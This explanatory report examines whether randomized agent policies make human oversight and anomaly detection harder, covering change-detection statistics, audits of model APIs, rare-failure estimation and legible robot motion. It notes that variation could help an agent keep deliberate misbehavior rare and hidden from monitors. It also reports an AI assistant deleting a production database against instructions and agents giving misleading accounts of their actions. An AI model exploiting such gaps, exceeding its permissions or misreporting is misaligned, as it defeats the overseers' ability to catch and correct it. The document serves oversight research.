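# Do randomized agent policies make human oversight and anomaly detection harder?

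## What a randomized policy is and what an overseer has to notice

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or an autonomous program, chooses its actions. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. A randomized, or stochastic, policy draws each action from a probability distribution, so the agent can act differently in identical situations without anything being wrong. An overseer is the person or automated monitor that watches the agent and can question, stop or correct it. Overseers often look for faults by comparing what an agent does with what it normally does, and under a randomized policy, normal behavior varies even when the situation doesn't. Whether that variation makes faults harder to catch depends partly on statistics and partly on how people and monitoring software work in practice. Few studies have varied an agent's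 randomness and then measured what its overseer missed, so most of the evidence is indirect.

A delivery robot carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward reaches a junction where it can take the east or the west corridor. A deterministic policy is a function a = π(s) that gives one action a for each situation, or state, s, for instance "at the junction, go east". A randomized policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s, such as π(east | junction) = 0.9 and π(west | junction) = 0.1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, has a similar robot with four directions, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in one state and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in another, so an agent can be more random in some states than in others. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 in every state. There is no sharp break between the two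 kinds, since a robot whose randomized policy sends it east 999 times in 1,000 looks nearly deterministic to anyone watching it.

### Where the variation comes from

Suppose the overseer sees the robot go east on Monday and west on Tuesday. There are at least four innocent explanations.

The robot may be exploring, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Exploration is part of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, in which the agent takes the best action it knows with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. If ε is 0.2 and the random choice is equally likely to be either corridor, a robot that prefers east will go west on one trip in ten. Without exploring, the robot might never discover that the west corridor had become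 quicker.

Or training may have finished, and the robot may still be sampling from a policy that gives both corridors some probability. At the junction this looks the same as exploration, but over a month the two may look different, because designers usually reduce exploration as learning proceeds, while a finished policy doesn't change. Some designers want to keep the randomness. Bista points out that opponents may exploit predictable behavior in games and other settings with several agents.

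A deterministic policy can produce the same record in a changing environment. If a cleaning cart blocks the east corridor on Tuesday, a deterministic robot that can sense the cart will go west. This will look random to an overseer who sees only a log of corridors, but not to one who also sees the cart. How random an agent looks therefore depends on how much of its situation the overseer can observe.

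The last source is the computing hardware. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents at a sampling temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at zero, results can differ between runs because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers.

In a laboratory, engineers can separate some of these sources. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does so for one common training method by giving each random operation, including exploration, its own generator and seed (the starting number from which a program generates its random choices). An overseer in the hospital usually has only the trips as evidence.

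### Entropy and entropy rate

Entropy measures how uncertain the next action is. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

measured in bits. If the robot takes each corridor half the time, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If it goes east nine times in ten, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If it always goes east, H is zero.

Most steps in a trip involve no choice. The entropy rate is the entropy of the agent's trajectory divided by its number of steps, as that number grows large. If a trip takes ten steps and only the step at the junction is uncertain, the 90/10 robot has an entropy rate of about 0.047 bits per step. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) measures predictability by this rate, on the grounds that standard inference methods forecast a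 low-entropy process more easily.

Their definition concerns the states the agent passes through, so it mixes the randomness of the policy with that of the environment. They also define a second quantity that excludes the policy's randomness by averaging only the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the hospital's west corridor has a fire door that is shut half the time, at random. From the junction, the 90/10 robot ends up in the east corridor with probability 0.9, beyond the open door with probability 0.05 and in front of the shut door with probability 0.05, which gives 0.57 bits of uncertainty. The door contributes 0.1 bits, because it adds one bit on a tenth of the trips, and the policy contributes the other 0.47. Making the policy deterministic does not always make the agent's path easier to predict. The total would fall to zero if the robot always went east, but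 it would rise to 1 bit if the robot always went west.

Entropy measures how hard an agent's actions are to predict, but whether a fault would stand out also depends on what the faulty behavior looks like.

### What the overseer has to do

The overseer of such a robot has to do four things: form an expectation of normal behavior (the baseline), notice when the robot departs from it, work out the cause, and step in early enough to matter. That may mean within a minute if the robot is heading towards the wrong ward, or within a few seconds if it is heading towards a staircase.

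Randomness affects each part of oversight. An overseer can learn a baseline of "always east" in a few trips, but "east nine times in ten" takes many more. A single trip west is then only weak evidence that something is wrong. The overseer has to work out whether it was an ordinary random draw or the result of a blocked corridor or a failing sensor, and waiting for more trips to find out uses up the time for stepping in. AI agents are also hard to diagnose for reasons other than randomness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts older systems, whose overseers checked a single output such as a risk score, with agents that take many steps without direct human involvement. It also reports that agents can give misleading accounts of why they acted, so asking the agent whether it meant to go west may not help.

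An overseer has to notice anomalies, which are behaviors produced by something other than the intended policy in its intended conditions, such as a fault, a changed model or a wrong goal. Whether behavior is anomalous depends on its cause, not on how unusual it looks. The 90/10 robot is not behaving anomalously when it goes west as designed, even though that is unusual. A robot with a dead sensor that happens to go east looks ordinary, but its behavior is anomalous because the fault produced it.

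Since the overseer sees only appearances, it will make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is an anomaly with no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm while the agent is behaving normally. An alarm during an anomaly is a hit. These terms come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes as a framework for studying human oversight. The paper argues that oversight is effective only if people detect errors reliably. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell errors from normal output, from response bias, which is how readily the overseer reports an error.

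Suppose the overseer raises an alarm whenever the robot goes west. Suppose also that a steering fault affects 10 in every 1,000 trips, and that on those trips the robot chooses its corridor at random, with even odds.

| Normal behavior | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always east | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| East 90%, west 10% | 5 | 99 | about 5% |
| East 50%, west 50% | 5 | 495 | 1% |

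The overseer catches the same five faulty trips in every row, but the number of normal trips that look just like them changes. An overseer worn down by 99 false alarms could act on only half of the west trips, though it would then also lose half its hits. This would shift its response bias without improving its sensitivity. In the last row, the fault doesn't change the robot's choice of corridor, so no record of corridors, however long, could reveal the fault.

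### The worry and the reply

The case against randomized policies is serious. When nothing is in a deterministic robot's way, a single west trip shows that something has changed. The same trip by a randomized robot shows very little, so the overseer must either investigate every rare action or let them pass. Investigating them all is tiring, and people who have answered dozens of false alarms tend to answer the next one slowly or not at all. Letting them pass means faults can go unnoticed. Reruns are also much less useful, because an engineer who repeats a suspicious trip may see the robot take the other corridor by chance. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar complaint about language-model agents, whose varying sequences of actions complicate audits of whether they followed the rules. They observe that safety-critical industries treat variance as a liability; the US Federal Aviation Administration,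 for example, requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Training will not remove the problem by default because, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning gives agents no incentive to be predictable and often pushes them to randomize.

The best reply comes from Shewhart (1931), who asked in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* how a telephone manufacturer could tell ordinary variation from trouble. He noted that if you write the letter *a* over and over, no two come out alike, yet yours can still be told apart from someone else's. He concluded that "a controlled quality will not be a constant quality", and he counted a phenomenon as controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. Few people would bet on the price of a stock thirty years from now, but many would bet on the proportion of heads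 in a hundred tosses of a penny then. On this view, a robot that goes west on a tenth of its trips is predictable enough to oversee, and if it starts going west on a third of them, the overseer has reason to investigate.

Shewhart's data show how this works. For one type of apparatus, inspectors examined about 480 pieces a month and found an average of 1.1% defective. The figures for May (3.0%) and October (2.8%) fell outside the limits he had set for chance variation. For another type, they examined about 150 pieces a month and found an average of just under 1% defective. February's figure was also 3.0%, but it fell within the limits because percentages from smaller samples vary more by chance. Shewhart added that no theorem could justify such limits, only experience that they worked. For example, in 204 measurements of a new insulating material, taken in groups of four, several group averages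 fell outside the limits. Researchers found and removed several causes, and in the next series every average fell within the limits.

This is good evidence that an observer can find faults amid random variation, but it comes from factories and depends on two conditions that an agent may not meet. First, the distribution has to be stable. Shewhart reports that most production processes were not stable at first, and an agent that is still learning changes its own baseline. Second, the observer needs many comparable cases. A hospital robot provides them daily, but Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An act like that can do its harm before an overseer has seen enough past behavior to estimate the distribution well.

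Consistent automation may also make human overseers less attentive. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing when the automation failed. This is weak support for randomized policies, because the study varied how often the automation was right, not how randomly it chose among acceptable actions, and the effect vanished when monitoring was the participants' only task.

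### Next action, distribution, outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three things an overseer might want to predict: the agent's next action, the distribution of its actions over many occasions, and the outcome. With the 50/50 robot nobody can say which corridor comes next. Anybody can say that it will use each about equally, and if both corridors are clear and equally long, that the medicine will arrive on time. The reverse also happens. A robot that always goes west has a perfectly predictable action at the junction and, thanks to the fire door, an uncertain arrival. (Legibility, which is how quickly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions, is a different property again.)

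Rabanser and colleagues measure something close to each level in language-model agents by running every task five times. Sequence consistency compares the order of actions between runs, and distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs. Outcome consistency measures how close the agent comes to always succeeding or always failing. An agent lacks outcome consistency if it gets through a maze on one attempt and fails the same maze on the next, an example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026). For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0.36 for one that succeeds four times in five, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score doesn't show whether the behavior is good.

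A study of 15 models found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order much more, a pattern it calls "what but not when". Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The study did not test any overseer, but the pattern suggests that a monitor comparing the frequencies of actions would have a steadier baseline than one checking each step against a script. The frequency monitor would, however, miss a fault that changed only the order.

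Which level matters depends on what could go wrong. A nurse stepping out of a doorway needs to know where the robot will go in the next two seconds, and long-run proportions don't help her. The technician who reads the logs each week can work with the proportions. Ward staff mostly care whether the medicine arrives.

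## How randomness changes the statistics of detecting an anomaly

Shewhart's inspectors could pick out a bad month because they had hundreds of pieces to examine. An agent's overseer usually wants an answer sooner, so it matters how many actions the overseer must see to notice a fault, and how fast that number grows as normal behavior becomes more varied. Statisticians can calculate both precisely if the overseer knows what normal and faulty behavior look like. Detection takes longer if the overseer has to learn what is normal by watching, and longer still if the behavior they are looking for is very rare.

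### Weighing a single action

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, as the hospital robot chooses between the east and west corridors, and a fault makes it take B 30% of the time. How strongly a B suggests a fault depends on how often the healthy agent takes B. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if the agent is faulty by its probability if the agent is healthy. If the healthy agent takes B 1% of the time, a B has a ratio of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and an A has a ratio of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. If the healthy agent takes B 10% of the time, the ratios are 3 for a B and about 0.78 for an A.

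When each action is independent of the last, the ratios multiply. Suppose the overseer watches ten actions and sees three Bs. With the 1% baseline, this record is 30³ × 0.707⁷, or about 2,400, times as likely under the fault as under normal operation. With the 10% baseline, it is only 4.6 times as likely, which is weak grounds for stopping a robot.

A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the ratio passes a chosen threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classic result that no other test with the same probability of a false alarm misses fewer faults than this one. So the overseer of the 10% agent can't recover the lost evidence by applying a different test to the same ten actions.

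It is easier to work with logarithms, because then the evidence adds instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Against the 1% baseline, each B adds ln 30 = 3.40 nats of evidence for the fault, and each A takes away 0.35. A faulty agent produces Bs 30% of the time, so on average an action adds

0.3 × 3.40 − 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.78 nats.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the faulty distribution f₁ from the normal one f₀:

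D = Σ f₁(x) ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Against the 10% baseline, it is about 0.15 nats, so the same fault gives a fifth as much evidence per action.

### Adding up the evidence

A fault can start at any time, so the overseer has to keep checking. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring the quality of language models' output, a test designed for a 5% error rate raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another when it was re-run at every observation.

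Keeping a running total of the evidence since the first day doesn't work either. The total falls by about 0.12 nats per action while the 10% agent is healthy. After 1,000 healthy actions it would be about −116, and if the agent then became faulty, the total would need about 750 more actions to return to zero.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM detector, which never lets the total fall below zero:

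Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln [f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]), starting from W₀ = 0.

The overseer raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Xie and colleagues show that this is equivalent to estimating, after every action, when a fault most likely began, if there is one, and then weighing the evidence since then. They contrast it with Shewhart's chart, which tests each observation or batch separately and so ignores the evidence that builds up slowly after a small change.

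The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the two relationships. The average number of actions between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b, since a healthy agent has to produce b nats of misleading evidence by luck. Once a fault begins, the total climbs by about D per action and so reaches b after about b/D actions. If the overseer can accept one false alarm in every γ actions, b should be about ln γ, which gives

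detection delay ≈ ln γ / D.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no detector can do appreciably better than this, and that Page's detector roughly matches it. His measure of delay assumes that the fault begins at the worst moment and after the most misleading run of normal actions. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of his early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

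Suppose the overseer allows one false alarm per 10,000 actions, so the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats. The fault is the same in every row below.

| How often the healthy agent takes B | Evidence from one B (nats) | Evidence from one A (nats) | Divergence (nats per action) | Approximate delay (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | conclusive | −0.36 | infinite | 3 |
| 1% | +3.40 | −0.35 | 0.78 | 12 |
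| 10% | +1.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 60 |
| 20% | +0.41 | −0.13 | 0.028 | 330 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | never detected |

In the first row, a single B is enough to detect the fault, so the delay is just the wait for the first B. Against the 1% baseline, three Bs with no more than two As among them will set off the alarm. Against the 10% baseline, even an unbroken run of Bs must be nine long to set it off. If the hospital robot passes the junction 20 times a day, its overseer would need about half a day to catch the fault in the second row and three days in the third.

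The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. When the healthy and faulty rates are close, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap makes the delay about four times as long. Fewer false alarms, by contrast, come fairly cheaply. Allowing one per million actions instead of one per 10,000 lengthens the delay from 12 actions to 18 in the second row and from 60 to 90 in the third. (An engineer could also run the formula backwards, from a tolerable delay to a limit on how much the agent may vary.)

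These figures are approximate lower bounds for any observer who sees only the actions and keeps to the same rate of false alarms. A nurse who glances at a passing robot isn't keeping a running total, and Xie and colleagues give an example of what such an observer could overlook. They simulated readings that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, then raised the average to 0.1 after the 500th reading. The change is invisible in a plot of the readings, but CUSUM flagged it 60 readings later. Halving the threshold would have sped up detection, but it would also have caused a false alarm at the 112th reading.

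The theory also assumes that the overseer knows what the fault looks like. Suppose the detector expects Bs to rise from 10% to 30%, but the actual fault raises them only to 15%. The total will still drift downwards on average, because it drifts upwards only when Bs exceed about 19%. The alarm would go off only by chance, however long the overseer waited. A detector tuned to smaller faults would do better here, but it would react more slowly to large ones.

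Treating an agent's actions as independent is another simplification, since what an agent does next usually depends on what it has just done. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for deployed language models, the relevant change is in the distribution of the next observation given the past. The detector can then use the probability of each action given the history so far. This works in principle, but the overseer must know many more probabilities than if the actions were independent.

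### Why entropy doesn't settle the matter

In the table, a more random agent is harder to oversee. But the formula contains the divergence between normal and faulty behavior, whereas entropy describes normal behavior alone. A more random agent can have a larger divergence, which would make its faults easier to detect.

A fault takes longer to detect when it produces actions that the healthy agent also takes. An agent that spreads its trips evenly over eight permitted routes has an entropy of 3 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the agent that takes B 1% of the time. Yet if a fault sends the first agent down a ninth route, the overseer knows immediately, because a healthy agent never goes there. The overseer of the nearly deterministic agent needs to see about 12 actions to have enough evidence.

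Randomness can even expose a fault. If the eight-route agent gets stuck on route 3, every trip adds ln 8 = 2.08 nats of evidence, and CUSUM raises the alarm on the fifth trip. If the healthy agent had always taken route 3, its behavior would have looked the same after it got stuck. This wouldn't matter while route 3 remained the right choice, but the overseer would discover the fault only when the agent needed to take another route.

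A small change to an agent's preferences can also be much easier to detect when the agent is more random. Many agents, including language models, compute a score for each option and convert the scores into probabilities. Suppose a fault adds 1 to the score for B, which multiplies the odds of B by about 2.7. If the agent used to take B half the time, it now takes it 73% of the time, and detection takes about 83 actions. If it used to take B 1% of the time, it now takes it 2.7% of the time, and detection takes about 950 actions.

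Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used this effect to monitor language models that users reach through an API, an interface for sending requests to a company's servers. The company can change such a model without telling anyone. In their analysis, as the sampling temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes nearly impossible to detect on a prompt with one clear favorite for the next token (a word or piece of a word), because the change is too weak to displace the favorite. But if two tokens are tied, the same change breaks the tie, and the model gives one answer instead of a mixture of two.

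They therefore searched for prompts with ties and monitored those. With five prompts, 50 reference samples of each and three new samples of each at every check, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next-best method that used only the text of the answers scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's public changelog. This is good evidence that variable behavior can be the most informative kind. But the method depends on choosing the test prompts, and an overseer who can only watch has to wait for a tie to come up.

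The divergence also depends on what the overseer measures. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts hallucinating. It estimates a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token for a monitor that reads 33 numerical features of the model's output, and about 4.6 nats for an ideal observer who could see which tokens were hallucinated. For an agent whose actions vary a lot, a better sensor may improve detection more than a less random policy would.

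### The cost of learning the baseline

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer knows exactly how often the healthy agent takes each action, but the overseer usually has to estimate this baseline from a sample. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classical detectors often set their thresholds by assuming that normal data follow a known or simply structured distribution, which is impractical for the varied inputs and outputs of generative AI.

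The standard error of a rate q estimated from n observations is √(q(1 − q)/n). For an agent that takes B 10% of the time, this error is 3 percentage points after 100 actions and 1 point after 900. About 6% of samples of 100 actions will contain five or fewer Bs. An overseer who estimated a normal rate of 5% from such a sample and set up CUSUM with it would get false alarms roughly a hundred times as often as with the correct baseline.

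An overseer also can't easily learn that an agent never does something. If B has probability p, the chance of seeing no Bs in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n actions without a B, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). A thousand actions without a B are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, and detecting the 30% fault against that baseline takes about eight actions. One B is conclusive only if the overseer has some other reason to think a healthy agent can't produce it, such as a locked door or a line in the agent's code.

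The problem is worse for language models because they have too many possible responses to count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples, one from a trusted copy of a model and the other from an API advertised as serving it. Counting identical responses fails because a small sample may contain no duplicates. The paper's best test counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, then checks whether responses match less well between the two samples than within each one.

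With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt from each source, this test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. The changes were watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per service, it flagged 11. Passing such a test does not prove that a service is faithful to the original model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on unofficial resellers of model access, cautions that a pass covers only the samples examined.

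Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of API requests by sending each of 100 prompts once and comparing the response with 100 responses from their own copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, its response should be equally likely to fall at any rank among those 100. They then let the provider swap in a different model for some fraction of requests and averaged the test's power over all fractions from none to all. When the substitute was a version of the model quantized to 4 bits, average power was between 0.39 and 0.64. With 8-bit versions, it was about 0.05 for two of the three models, no better than raising alarms at random 5% of the time.

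Both tests compare the API with a single reference distribution, but honest providers' outputs differ because they choose different temperatures and hidden instructions, and some penalize repetition, usually without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, required a test to tolerate the whole range of legitimate settings. When they raised the thresholds in versions of the two earlier tests enough to pass every honest provider, both had zero power, with 200 requests, to detect a provider that swapped the model on 10% of them.

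Their own method scores how surprising each response is, compared with how surprising the model's responses ought to be:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, and its expected value is the entropy. A response full of unlikely words therefore isn't suspicious if the model was very uncertain at those points. The method then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of responses and counts the responses that still look strange. In four settings, covering two models and both short and long responses, it detected the 10% swap with power 0.33, 0.69, 0.89 and 1.00. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the two lowest figures to 0.62 and 0.93. Without the temperature adjustment, power fell to zero in three of the four settings. One substitute, an earlier release of the same model, remained almost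 undetectable on long responses regardless of the number of requests.

It helps an overseer to account for legitimate variation before looking for faults, rather than just raising the threshold until the alarms stop. The overseer also has to account for all of that variation. In one setting, when Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar parameters out of their range of legitimate behavior, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

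Raising the threshold is nevertheless a simple solution, and it is used in practice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 services for more than four months. To avoid false alarms from the noisier services, the monitor reported a change only when its test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above that service's recent average. This is sensible, but a change must be larger to be reported on a noisy service than on a quiet one.

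Newer methods try to avoid the need for a calibrated baseline threshold. They work like a gambler who bets repeatedly that something has changed. If nothing has, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so large winnings are evidence of a change. In *Who Drifted*, a detector of this kind controlled false alarms without any calibration data and caught a subtle change that a calibrated classical detector missed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) added a tolerance setting so that an overseer can ignore changes too small to matter. Its test detected changes in a model's toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts.

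Most of these studies compare one test with another rather than a more random agent with a less random one. They show that a test can need hundreds of samples when the baseline is noisy, but they don't measure how many fewer it would need with a less random agent. They also study automated tests for whether a model has changed, so they are only indirect evidence about human overseers or about faults such as a dead sensor.

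### Behaviors too rare to see in testing

The rule of three also limits what testing can establish. A deterministic agent that behaves well in one situation will do so whenever exactly that situation recurs, but a randomized agent that behaves well 300 times in a row could still misbehave 1% of the time. Lowering that figure to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

A rare fault is also much harder to notice when the agent's normal behavior varies. Suppose a fault causes one extra B in every 1,000 actions. If the healthy agent never takes B, the overseer will catch the fault at the first B, after about 1,000 actions. If the healthy agent takes B 10% of the time, the fault raises this to 10.1%, and by Lorden's formula detection takes about 1.7 million actions. This variation would also help an agent that deliberately kept its misbehavior rare.

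*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured how much a single test can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, which makes it nearly deterministic, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

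This is fairly direct evidence that randomness hides bad behavior from a tester who looks only once. A deterministic model would not necessarily be easy to test, though, because real users phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who tried one wording of each request would still miss many harmful answers.

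Testers can estimate how often a model behaves in a rare way without waiting for the behavior to turn up by chance. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way of recognizing harmful answers, so an outside overseer often couldn't use it.

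Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how to use a small test to predict rare bad behavior in a large deployment. For each query, they used the probability p that it elicits the behavior, which is informative even if every answer in the test was fine. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. So they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to elicit the behavior.

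In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to elicit harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they understate the risk. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was especially risky. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of eliciting harmful output, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

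A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that rough is still far better than treating a clean test as zero risk. The main weakness is the assumption that deployment queries resemble test queries, since adversaries have good reason to send different ones. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten queries that happened to score highest. Later work reports related problems. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that some estimators collapse to zero for the rarest failures, which an overseer could easily mistake for safety. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied rare but extreme resource use by 12 models, reports that its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts as well as the model.

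## Inferring an agent's goal when its actions vary

A nurse who meets the hospital robot in a corridor is more likely to consider where it is going than to run a statistical test on its movements. If she can work out its destination, she may not care which route it takes, and she can step in if it is heading for the wrong ward. Robotics researchers have studied this kind of inference mainly to help people work alongside robots. Their experiments measure how well people infer a robot's goal, not how well they catch its faults, so they provide only indirect evidence about oversight. But they do show which kinds of variation help an observer and which are misleading.

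### From goal to action, and from action to goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that engineers had often treated as one, and calls them "fundamentally different and often contradictory". Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. Motion can be predictable without being legible, just as a scrawled diary can look the way the writer's friends would expect and still be hard to read.

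Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that observers expect a robot to be efficient, and they represent efficiency by a cost C, which might be the length of the path. Observers don't rule out inefficient paths, but they consider them exponentially less likely:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]),

where ξ is a path. The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer uses Bayes' rule to give each possible goal G a probability:

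P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here P(G) is the goal's probability before the robot moves, and V_G(Q) is the minimum cost of a path from Q to G. The exponents sum to the negative of the detour the robot would have made so far if it were going to G, so a longer detour makes G less likely.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion, which lasts for a time T:

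legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t.

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, so a robot that reveals its goal only on arrival scores badly.

A small example shows how the two properties can conflict. Suppose two ward doors are 2 m apart on a wall 10 m ahead of a robot, which starts opposite the midpoint between them and is going to the right-hand door. The cost is the distance in meters. If the robot takes the direct path, an observer will give the correct door a probability of 55% at the halfway point. If it instead swings out to 3 m right of the center line by halfway, that probability is 73%. But the second path is 1.2 m longer, so an observer who already knew the destination would consider it less than a third as likely as the direct one.

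Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost based on squared velocity, which also favors direct paths. Their program started from the most predictable path and adjusted it repeatedly to raise the legibility score, which produced exaggerated motion that no one had programmed. With two goals, bending the path further always raised the score, so the score alone did not limit how strange the motion could become. In a scene with an obstacle, the program moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, which an overseer could easily mistake for a fault.

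### How far exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew which object was the target.

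The direct paths matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The exaggerated paths scored 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for the direct paths and 2.5 for random guessing. So the two properties do conflict, but the conflict was modest in this experiment, where the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

HERB was an exception, because its exaggerated path matched expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. An overseer's baseline can therefore be wrong even for a robot with no randomness.

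In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point at which exaggerating a motion stops making its goal clearer. They made seven versions of a dot's path, each with a different cap on how inefficient it could be, and collected usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose as the cap increased to 40 and then leveled off. At the highest cap, 320, people tended either to guess very early or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing.

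The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of three of the paths. People were more accurate and more confident with the cap at 40 than with either the direct path or the cap at 320. With the cap at 320, they were also more inclined to believe the dot was going to neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest people who see such odd motion may conclude that a robot is malfunctioning, which would be a false alarm.

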